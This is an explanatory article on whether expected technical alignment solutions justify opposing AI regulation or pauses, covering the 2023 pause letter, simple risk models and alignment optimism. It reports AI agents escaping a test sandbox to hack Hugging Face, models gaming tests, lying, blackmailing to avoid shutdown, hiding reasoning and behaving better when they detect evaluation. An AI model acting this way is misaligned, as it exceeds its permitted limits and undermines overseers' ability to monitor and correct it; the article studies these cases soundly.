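# Future technical solutions as an argument against AI regulation or pauses

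## What is the argument, and who makes it?

People who oppose binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI), or a pause in its development, sometimes argue that researchers will find technical ways to make advanced AI safe, so governments and companies need not hold it back now. Some AI company executives, computer scientists and commentators make this argument. It drew wide attention in 2023, in replies to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and returned in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies themselves called for slower development. Many opponents worry instead that a rule or pause would let a rival country or company take the lead, and the same speaker may give both reasons.

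### Alignment, rules and pauses

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* recounts an example of failure that became public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that can take actions on their own. Instead of just taking the test as OpenAI intended, hundreds of agents broke out of their test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated a website. Researchers are working on techniques to prevent such behaviour, but many of these do not exist yet or have not yet been shown to work. Such a technique becomes a promised solution when someone cites it as a reason for acting differently today.

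A binding rule is a legal duty on AI developers with a penalty for breaking it. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, and the European Commission can fine a company that does not comply. A developer can break or withdraw a voluntary pledge without such a penalty. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported one such pledge in September 2026, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, committed to letting independent safety auditors monitor his laboratory.

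A pause is a halt to training or releasing AI systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT and its competitors as before.

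Pacing is a milder proposal in which developers deliberately slow down, especially in using AI to build better AI, without necessarily halting. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Amodei does not favour an all-out halt.

### The 2023 letter and the replies to it

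The dispute became public with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only days earlier. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures.

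The signatories also argued that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Several critics instead expected that confidence to come from building the systems. Both sides were counting on technical progress in safety, but they disagreed about whether development should wait for it.

The companies themselves said little at first, Meyer (2023) observed on 30 March in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. There was plenty of other commentary, much of it critical. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause when asked about the letter on a podcast (Mollman, 2023). Altman responded in mid-April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023) and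 said that OpenAI was not then training a new version of GPT-4. He agreed with parts of the letter, however. He approved of taking time to study a model's safety and said OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it (Business Today, 2023).

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was blunter. On the day the story broke, Fortune (2023) quoted him calling the moratorium "a terrible idea". He pointed to useful applications in education, healthcare and food, and said that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that their doing so would make matters worse. The following week he joined Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, in an online discussion titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. LeCun argued that people clever enough to build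 superintelligent machines would very probably be clever enough to give them good objectives. Ng thought redoubling work on safety was more constructive than a blanket pause. ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023) noted that Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also opposed the six-month halt.

Some of those who declined to sign the pause letter still took the danger seriously. In May 2023, Altman and other industry leaders among them signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit (Fortune, 2023). The statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but did not call for any halt to AI training.

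By September 2026, the sides had shifted. Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reported. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown.

### The premises and the conclusion

Speakers rarely state the argument in full. Written out, it has four premises.

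1. A technical solution will arrive before the danger does.
2. Developers will adopt the solution once it exists.
3. A rule or pause would not help the solution along, and may delay it.
4. The harm that occurs in the meantime will be tolerable.

The conclusion is that nobody should impose a rule or pause now.

People can defend the first premise, that a solution will arrive before the danger, by arguing either that safety research will succeed sooner or that the danger will come later. In 2023 LeCun and Ng relied at least as much on the second argument. They thought AI of human-level generality was decades away, and Ng doubted that six months could matter much over that time. The strength of this argument depends heavily on when someone makes it. By 2026 one of Anthropic's co-founders thought that AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027, according to 80,000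 Hours.

The argument also has to assume that companies will adopt safety techniques, because a technique can't make a company's systems safer if the company doesn't use it. Zuckerberg expects customers and courts to push companies to do so. "Any lab that doesn’t focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote in a post quoted by TechCentral.ie, adding that companies face liability if their systems cause harm. But commercial pressure can also lead companies to weaken their safeguards. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

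The third premise requires showing that a pause would delay safety work, but critics often argue more generally that it would harm innovation. Ng's point about healthcare and education is a reason to dislike a pause, but it does not show that safety work would be delayed. LeCun came closer when he argued that regulating research and development would only reduce the knowledge available for making the technology safer. The letter's signatories expected a pause to advance safety work, since they intended the six months for writing and auditing safety protocols.

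The libertarian magazine *Reason* made the plainest statement on interim harm. Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, replied on 30 March that human beings advance through trial and error and would do so with AI too. A few months later, Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, added that the letter's standard of confidence in effect required nearly perfect foresight, and listed past predictions of catastrophe that had failed. Trial and error works when people survive the errors, but Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance that AI drives humanity to extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, according to Hindustan Times. Anyone who shares that estimate will find the fourth premise very hard to accept.

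The argument is for delaying regulation, because its conclusion applies only to the present. Someone who accepts it can still support strict rules later. Bailey quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who accepted that future AI systems may fail in new ways and that people may then want new controls. Hanson objected to designing those controls before anyone knows much about the failures.

### Four versions

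The argument comes in four versions, which differ in where the solution is supposed to come from.

Some people think alignment is on course, meaning safety methods are improving fast enough to keep up with more capable systems. LeCun held a version of this view. He was confident that engineers would design good objectives, though he expected future systems to work quite differently from those of 2023.

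Others expect AI to do the research. OpenAI set up its "Superalignment" team in 2023 with a plan to build, within four years, a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem (introduction to the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

Some also argue that releasing gradually more capable systems improves safety, because developers can use what they learn from each one to make the next safer. Developers call this iterative deployment, and Altman defended it in February 2023 as a way to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

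Finally, some people expect verified AI, meaning AI systems mathematically proven to meet a safety specification, relative to a stated model of the world. If such proofs were coming soon, a government might prefer to wait and then require them instead of writing looser rules today.

### Three degrees of use

Someone can be optimistic about any of these solutions without opposing a rule, and can hold either view without influencing policy.

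In the first degree, a speaker is optimistic. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 and wrote in its subtitle that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". A reader could accept this forecast about research and still want a pause until the work is finished. Leike himself warned, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved." *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, is similarly mixed. It reports that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

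In the second degree, a speaker uses the optimism as a reason against a particular rule or pause. Zuckerberg did this on 15 September 2026. Responding to the debate about "slowing progress on capabilities until alignment catches up", as quoted by Mathur (2026) in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he said that trust and alignment were quickly becoming what would set models apart. He argued that people will not want to use misaligned agents, so laboratories have a strong incentive to fix them. He named no technique but promised that the market would produce one, and as evidence he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse system for several months to work on safety and security. At a conference the same day, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, Huang said that a company that notices an unsafe product should pause and fix it, that companies can solve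 such problems themselves, and that neither new laws nor an industry-wide slowdown is necessary. Bailey's trial-and-error reply of March 2023 is a clearer example of the second degree, because he used a stated theory of how safety improves to argue against a named proposal.

In the third degree, a decision-maker adopts the reason. A president, legislator or regulator has to reject, weaken or drop a rule or pause, and there has to be evidence that the expected solution was among the reasons. A documented case is hard to find. The closest candidate from September 2026 does not qualify, because President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Silicon Valley figures close to the White House did endorse Zuckerberg's post, TechCentral.ie reported, which shows that the argument had an audience near the president but not that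 it influenced him. Zuckerberg runs a company that could slow down, so his own refusal might count as a decision, but it would take internal evidence to separate his expectations about alignment from Meta's commercial interest.

Much that looks like the second degree is actually the first. OpenAI presented its promise to solve alignment in four years as a research programme with a deadline, though the promise sounds like a reason to leave AI companies alone. Some optimism also depends on the measures that it seems to make unnecessary. According to Transformer, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work. Without that condition, the estimate would sound like a case against intervention.

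Other speakers oppose a rule for reasons unrelated to a future technical solution. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said in September 2026 that laboratories that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and he regards their pleas for government intervention as requests for protection from competition, Hindustan Times reported.

The same words can also make a stronger or weaker argument when someone else quotes them. Altman wrote his defence of gradual release in February 2023, a month before the pause letter, so he cannot have meant it as a reply. In July, Bailey quoted it in a case against the pause. The letter's signatories had quoted another passage from the same OpenAI statement, on the possible need for independent review and for limits on the growth of computing power, to argue that the time for a pause had come.

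## When would an expected solution be a good reason not to regulate or pause?

The argument's first premise is that safety researchers will find a solution before developers create the danger. A small model helps show how a pause would affect which happens first. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates about real AI.

### The race as arithmetic

Suppose that a working solution and dangerous capability arrive independently, at constant yearly rates *s* and *c*. A rate of 0.2 means an average wait of five years. The first of the two arrives at a rate of *s* + *c*, and the chance that it is the solution is *s*/(*s* + *c*). If *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3, that chance is 40%.

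A slowdown raises the chance that the solution comes first only if it slows capability proportionally more than it slows safety research. Suppose that a lasting slowdown cuts *c* by two-thirds, to 0.1. If it also slows safety research by a quarter, so that *s* falls to 0.15, the chance rises to 60%. But if it slows safety research by two-thirds as well, so that *s* falls to 0.067, the chance stays at 40%.

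A temporary pause improves the odds less. Suppose it lasts two years, during which the solution's rate is 0.15 a year and *c* is 0.1 (*c* stays above zero because some developers may evade the pause), and the old rates then return. The chance that at least one of the two events happens during the pause is 39%, and the solution comes first in 60% of those cases. If neither happens, the solution again has its original 40% chance of coming first. Overall, the solution comes first about 48% of the time.

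LeCun and Ng, who in 2023 thought human-level AI was decades away, would have chosen a much lower *c*. At *c* = 0.03, the solution comes first 87% of the time. A lasting slowdown that cuts both rates in the same proportions as the first one did would raise this to 94%. Confidence in a solution therefore makes a slowdown less valuable, but not harmful. An optimist can conclude that nobody should slow down only by adding some harm from slowing down, or by showing that it would slow safety research at least as much as capability research. The latter depends largely on whether safety researchers need stronger models to work on.

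### Will developers use the solution?

The second premise, that developers will adopt the solution, can matter more than a pause. If there is only a 50% chance that developers will use a solution found in time, the original 40% falls to 20%. A rule that raises the chance of adoption to 90% would raise the 20% to 36%, even without speeding up research.

| | Solution comes first | First, and used (probability 0.5) | First, and used under a rule (probability 0.9) |
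|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Two-year pause | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Lasting slowdown | 60% | 30% | 54% |

Even someone who is sure the solution will come first can therefore have a reason to want rules. In that case the chance of a good outcome would be 50% without the rule and 90% with it. Even if the rule slowed safety research from 0.2 to 0.09 a year, the overall chance would still be slightly better than with no rule.

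Zuckerberg's confidence in market pressure is more plausible for techniques that make products more useful, which would probably spread without a law, than for techniques that use a lot of computing power or delay releases, which probably would not. This supports a rule requiring such techniques more than it supports a pause, since developers cannot adopt a technique before it exists.

### Can researchers make use of the time?

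In the arrival model, a solution either exists or doesn't. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a more detailed model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), in which safety knowledge accumulates month by month and makes every later system less dangerous. Companies run one risk each month they operate their current system and another each time they move to a stronger one. A pause prevents the risk from moving to stronger systems, but the risk from operating current ones continues.

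Gan takes the scenario's main numbers from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026. At full speed, companies need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. That figure is high compared with the median estimates of the danger in surveys of AI researchers that Gan also cites, which are between 5% and 10%.

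In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, during which companies use their capability research computing power for safety research instead, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. But if safety research produces no useful knowledge, a rule that slows capability research by limiting it to 7.7% of a company's computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating models that it can't make safe.

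Optimism about safety research can thus be a reason for a pause, because a pause helps more when researchers can use the time well. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, so Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The fall to 15% follows from that judgment, so it is not independent evidence that pauses work.

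The arrival model also assumes that development returns to its old speed after a pause. It may go faster, because chips and algorithms can keep improving while companies hold back. If dangerous capability then arrived at a rate of 0.54 a year instead of 0.3, and stayed at that rate, the two-year pause would gain nothing. In Gan's scenario, however, catching up quickly can reduce the danger, because companies spend less time with each risky model. Even a 12-month pause in which researchers learn nothing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points if it comes at the start, though it raises the chance if it begins after about month 13. This result assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model doesn't depend on how fast companies do it. Those who fear a surge think speed does matter, partly because people would have less time to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them.

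A company or country that pauses alone also has limited time before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take about a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds a model around that estimate, in which the follower overtakes the leader after about 12 months.

### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligent AI could lead to many avoidable deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares launching superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

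Bostrom's basic model balances deaths from ordinary causes during the wait against the falling risk that the launch kills everyone. In this model, how long a wait an expected solution justifies depends on how quickly safety research reduces that risk. Suppose the risk today is 50%. If research reduces it by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90% a year it is less than two years, because the work is soon done.

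Much of this depends on two assumptions. First, Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400, which would make a launch worth a risk of death of up to 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Second, he counts only the interests of people alive today. He has shown in earlier work that someone who also cares about future generations could accept a far longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

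Bostrom thinks the most useful pause would often come after developers have built such a system but before they deploy it widely, and would last months or a few years. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Could a pause become permanent?

The arrival model cannot represent the danger that a pause never ends. If a ban held *c* at zero forever, the solution would be certain to come first, even if nobody was then allowed to build anything with it.

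Work has resumed after some past moratoriums and ended after others. In 1974 biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed the work under safety guidelines after a conference the following year. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on part of its nuclear power programme after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and eventually closed all its reactors.

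Bostrom describes one way this could happen with AI. Each generation of people in charge may postpone the launch again if they are healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause. A leading company's pause ends as competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue.

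How a pause would end also matters, because the risk of it becoming permanent is a stronger objection to an open-ended pause than to a short one with a fixed end. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months but set no maximum. If developers had to prove that a system was safe before they could resume, and nobody knew how to prove it, the pause could last indefinitely. An expiry date would reduce this risk, though legislators could still extend the pause.

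### Harms that the model leaves out

All dangers are equally serious in the arrival model, but waiting does much less damage when people can undo the harm. If an AI system gives bad financial advice, the company can withdraw it and compensate its customers, and regulators can write a better rule afterwards. They would not get that chance after an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is the catastrophe in Gan's model. Legislators can usually repeal a mistaken rule, although a ban that had become permanent might be very hard to lift.

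The model also leaves out harms that alignment does not address. A system that does what its user intends may help a user who intends harm. Developers can train it to refuse, but they may choose not to, and users may get around the refusal. In its proposal for regulating the most advanced AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed systems' tendency to deceive users and developers, along with their capacity to enable large cyber attacks and the malicious development of biological weapons. Someone certain that researchers would soon solve deception could still want a rule to address the other two.

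### Waiting for better knowledge

The best case for waiting is that legislators do not yet know what to require. Researchers may discover that a favoured safety technique doesn't work or doesn't suit the next kind of AI system. If the law already requires that technique, companies will spend money and researchers' time complying, and may neglect something better. People who take the risks of AI very seriously share this worry. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh warns that some proposals look great at first but fail once he traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

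"Law-following AI" illustrates the problem. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed requiring developers to build AI agents that obey the law, and requiring certification before some high-risk uses, particularly in government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) found the legal part of this workable but the technical part unproven. Capable models can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so a certificate might reward "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour". The paper recommends better tests, together with monitoring and restrictions after deployment, and does not conclude that everyone should wait.

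Supporters of early rules reply that a law can set a goal and leave the technique open. The Carnegie Endowment meant its proposal to cover future systems as well as current ones. The AI Futures Project gives an example of a rule that prescribes how companies use their resources and one that sets a goal. The first would require companies to use at least 25% of their computing power for published safety research and 70% for serving customers. The second would cap the existential risk each company may create, at 1% a month for example, and outside assessors would judge whether the company complies. The cap can stay the same when researchers find a better technique.

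A rule that adapts to bad news about safety research can produce the long delays that opponents of pauses fear. Gan points out that when a rule fixes how companies divide their computing power, everyone knows in advance how much it will delay development, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A cap instead fixes the risk, so the delay depends on that productivity. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

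A cap also requires assessors to measure the risk. Bostrom models simple pass-or-fail tests in which riskier systems fail more often, and finds that these tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Assessors would need much better tests to enforce a cap of 1% a month.

Leaving details for later can also cause problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 United States law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled. At the arrival model's rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of dangerous capability appearing within four years is about 70%. Such delays are also a reason not to put off legislating, because a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts drafting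 may finish long after the evidence arrives. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Some writers therefore want governments to prepare now and decide on most of the rules later. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise against overregulation in the short term but want governments to build the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly calls for institutions that can evaluate the most advanced systems and help policymakers judge whether new risks require more safeguards. Uncertainty about techniques is a good reason to postpone a law that prescribes one, but not to postpone creating institutions that could find out which techniques work.

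## Is alignment on course to be solved in time?

Alignment can improve and still fall behind the growth in AI use and capability. If developers halve the rate at which AI agents misbehave while companies give those agents ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents. Each incident may also do more damage if the agents have become more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes roughly this situation, but its graphs sketch the author's intuitions, so they can't show whether alignment is catching up. An optimist has to show both that alignment is improving and that it will keep improving once AI systems do things their developers cannot check.

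### Where the optimism comes from

As recently as 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values, according to Transformer. Leading systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about human values. Today's language models first learn to predict vast amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Predicting what people will write requires some grasp of what they value, so the resulting model "understands human values fairly innately", in the words of the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

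An AI can understand people's values without acting on them, as a con artist does. Developers use further training to make models act on those values. David Dalrymple, also known as davidad, who ran a British government programme on mathematically verified AI until 2026, thinks pretraining makes this much easier. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he points to experiments in which a model trained on insecure computer code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models have something like a single scale from good to evil, so that training a model in one virtue improves it in others. The same experiments also show how easily training can go wrong. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of the company's Claude models that is just as capable.

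Developers also have far more access to a neural network than parents have to a child's brain. The AI researcher Nora Belrose built her "white box" argument on this in 2023. Developers can read and change every number in a network, and training changes them automatically. If *θ* stands for all of those numbers and *L*(*θ*) for the error in the model's training answers, each step of training replaces *θ* with

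*θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*)

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and *η* sets the size of the step. The calculation runs through the whole network, so Belrose argued that a model can hardly hide anything from it. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost certainly make the plan less likely, because training favours the simplest solution that performs well and a secret murder plot does nothing for performance.

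The formula also shows the argument's weak point, which is that training responds only to what affects *L*. A plan that doesn't change the model's answers in training creates no error to correct, so Belrose has to rely on the claim that training tends to produce simpler models. If deceiving people makes the answers look better, training will strengthen the deception. Dalrymple thinks OpenAI caused this in its o3 model, which he calls "a pathological liar", by training it too heavily on passing tests.

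Researchers can read the numbers in a network but can work out only some of what they mean. Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect lies, and then used it to train the model to be honest. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. The model could have learned to fool the probe instead, but the probe kept working throughout training.

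The remaining reason for optimism is that AI has improved gradually. Many researchers once feared that they would have to align a superintelligent system correctly on the first attempt. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because new models cost too much and improve too slowly during training for one of them to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. Amodei still expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do many more things, including hide what they are doing. Systems can reach that point even if they improve steadily. Leike adds that AI is starting to automate AI research, so progress may not stay steady and developers may have little time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

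### Better scores on alignment tests

Leike bases much of his optimism on measurements. In *Alignment is not solved* he describes automated auditing, in which one AI model puts another into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. A third model judges the result. Anthropic's September 2025 model scored much better than its May models, and its November model scored better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best available.

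Earlier in 2025 Leike had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Several companies' models cheated on programming tests or lied often, and most of the models he lists would use blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with some fairly simple additional training, and he reports that this kind of misbehaviour has been close to zero in its models since September.

Garriga-Alonso thinks that some apparent misbehaviour is really obedience. In an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, a model played a stock trader. Colleagues gave it inside information and told it that everyone was counting on it. It made the illegal trade and covered it up. The model almost never did this when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that it was trying to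 do what its managers wanted. That is reassuring about its motives, but instructions can only prevent misbehaviour that someone has thought to discourage.

A model may recognise any of these tests as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, never misbehaves when it knows it is being tested, and recognises 80% of tests. Testers will then measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. Leike's team looked for this effect in the November model by examining its internal activity. They found and removed a set of training data that had made the model much more aware of being tested, and the resulting model was less aware and better behaved. If the model had been behaving well only because it knew it was being tested, its behaviour should have got worse. This is the best available answer to the objection, but it covers only one company's models, and Leike says he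 cannot speak for the others.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even when a model doesn't recognise the test. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test tasks without misbehaving. Testing also becomes less informative as developers train away the failures it reveals, because scores improve whether the training fixes the cause or only the symptoms the tests can detect.

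Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which offers another way to check them. Garriga-Alonso thinks this reasoning is largely honest and notes that no one has seen a model use it to plan a takeover. He makes an exception for models that developers have trained to hide their intentions. OpenAI's experiments suggest that developers could do this by accident, because a model trained to produce acceptable reasoning may keep cheating without writing about it. Dalrymple thinks that training the reasoning is harmless in itself. He blames rewarding a model for satisfying an automatic checker, and would have the model judge its own work against written principles instead.

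### Dalrymple's falling estimate

Transformer reported that Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. By July he put the chance of catastrophe below 5%.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals and davidad (David Dalrymple) discuss why Dalrymple has become more optimistic about alignment. AlphaGo's success had made him take AI danger more seriously, because it suggested that a machine could acquire dangerous strategic ability without acquiring any wisdom. Language models changed his mind. He thinks they now understand human values and can reflect on their own values well enough that further development will probably lead to systems with good values, even if AI systems increasingly improve themselves.

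Other people cannot easily check this. Dalrymple has questioned each new generation of models to see whether it was becoming wise, and he told The Cognitive Revolution that his evidence is so personal "that I can't even transfer the evidence". A model that had only learned to sound wise to someone like him might give him the same impression. Progress has been uneven even by his own test, as he thought two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were steps in the wrong direction.

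His estimate also measures something different from what many people fear. Dalrymple does not want humans to keep control of the long-term future. He thinks biological humans will inevitably lose power gradually, and that this is not necessarily bad. So some futures he would count as good would be failures to someone who wants AI to keep doing what people intend.

### Did the optimists oppose a pause?

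The researchers most often cited as optimists in 2026 have mostly not used their optimism to argue against regulation or a pause, though others have done so more directly.

| Speaker | Reason for optimism | Used against a rule or pause? |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023 | Engineers will give machines good objectives | Yes, against the six-month pause |
| Belrose, 2023 | Developers can inspect and modify networks | Yes, against any pause |
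| Leike, January 2026 | Falling misbehaviour in audits | No |
| Garriga-Alonso | Models learn good values from text and reason honestly | No, he wanted researchers to turn to other problems |
| Dalrymple, 2026 | Models are becoming wiser | Partly, as one of his reasons why a general slowdown is unworkable |
| Zuckerberg and Huang, September 2026 | Companies have an incentive to fix unsafe products | Yes, against an industry-wide slowdown |

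Belrose made her white box argument in an essay opposing a pause. She thought alignment was already going well and that researchers would learn less if they could test their ideas only on existing models. She also doubted that countries would agree to a worldwide pause and feared that enforcing one could lead to permanent tyranny, so her opposition did not depend on alignment alone.

Garriga-Alonso suggested that researchers shift their time to problems such as animal suffering, bioterrorism and the welfare of AI systems. He left his AI safety job in December 2025, telling Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

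Dalrymple calls even a 5–8% risk of catastrophe unacceptable. He says governments and companies could easily agree not to build the most dangerous systems if everyone believed the risk was 50% or more. He thinks they won't agree, because China is trying to make its own advanced chips and people see the risk as falling. Optimism about alignment can therefore weaken support for a pause even when the optimists don't oppose one. Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could agree to let only vetted organisations use the most capable models, which would limit misuse while both countries went on competing.

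Someone can also accept most of the optimists' case and want regulation because of it. Russell said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but that companies would not produce it without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk that people accept from nuclear reactors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents infiltrated the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

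An optimist can point out that the agents were apparently trying to better understand a test, not to gain power. They were also taking a test that called for hacking, so the incident is poor evidence of how often AI assistants misbehave in ordinary use. But it shows that large numbers of capable agents may pursue a goal far outside the limits their developer set.

Those numbers matter for Dalrymple's argument that groups of AIs can be safe even though individual systems will sometimes turn against their users. He reasons that if 20 AIs work together and each has a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect. If the AIs fail independently, the chance that 11 or more defect on the same day is indeed less than one in a trillion trillion. But if the same cause makes them all defect, the group is no safer than a single AI, and the chance of a defection over a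 year is about 31%. At Hugging Face, more than half of the agents joined in. Dalrymple wants the members of a group to have different instructions, and preferably to be different models, which might make their failures more independent. He thinks different instructions alone would probably be enough, but the incident is a reason to doubt that until someone tests it.

Dalrymple's explanation for why Claude models have behaved ruthlessly in some business simulations would not cover OpenAI's agents either. He suspects that Anthropic taught the models to treat tests as games by telling them during training that breaking the rules of a test was acceptable, and he says that no other company trains its models this way.

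The incident also complicates the claim that developers can correct mistakes as they go, because they must first notice them. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI could still correct the problem, but a week's delay would be much more serious if the agents were trying to avoid correction.

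### Christiano's case that the fixes are partial

In October 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope told Liron Shapira, in *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, that alignment had been "basically solved" for a couple of years. He gave much of the credit to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly. In his opening statement he argued only about the level of danger, not about rules or a pause.

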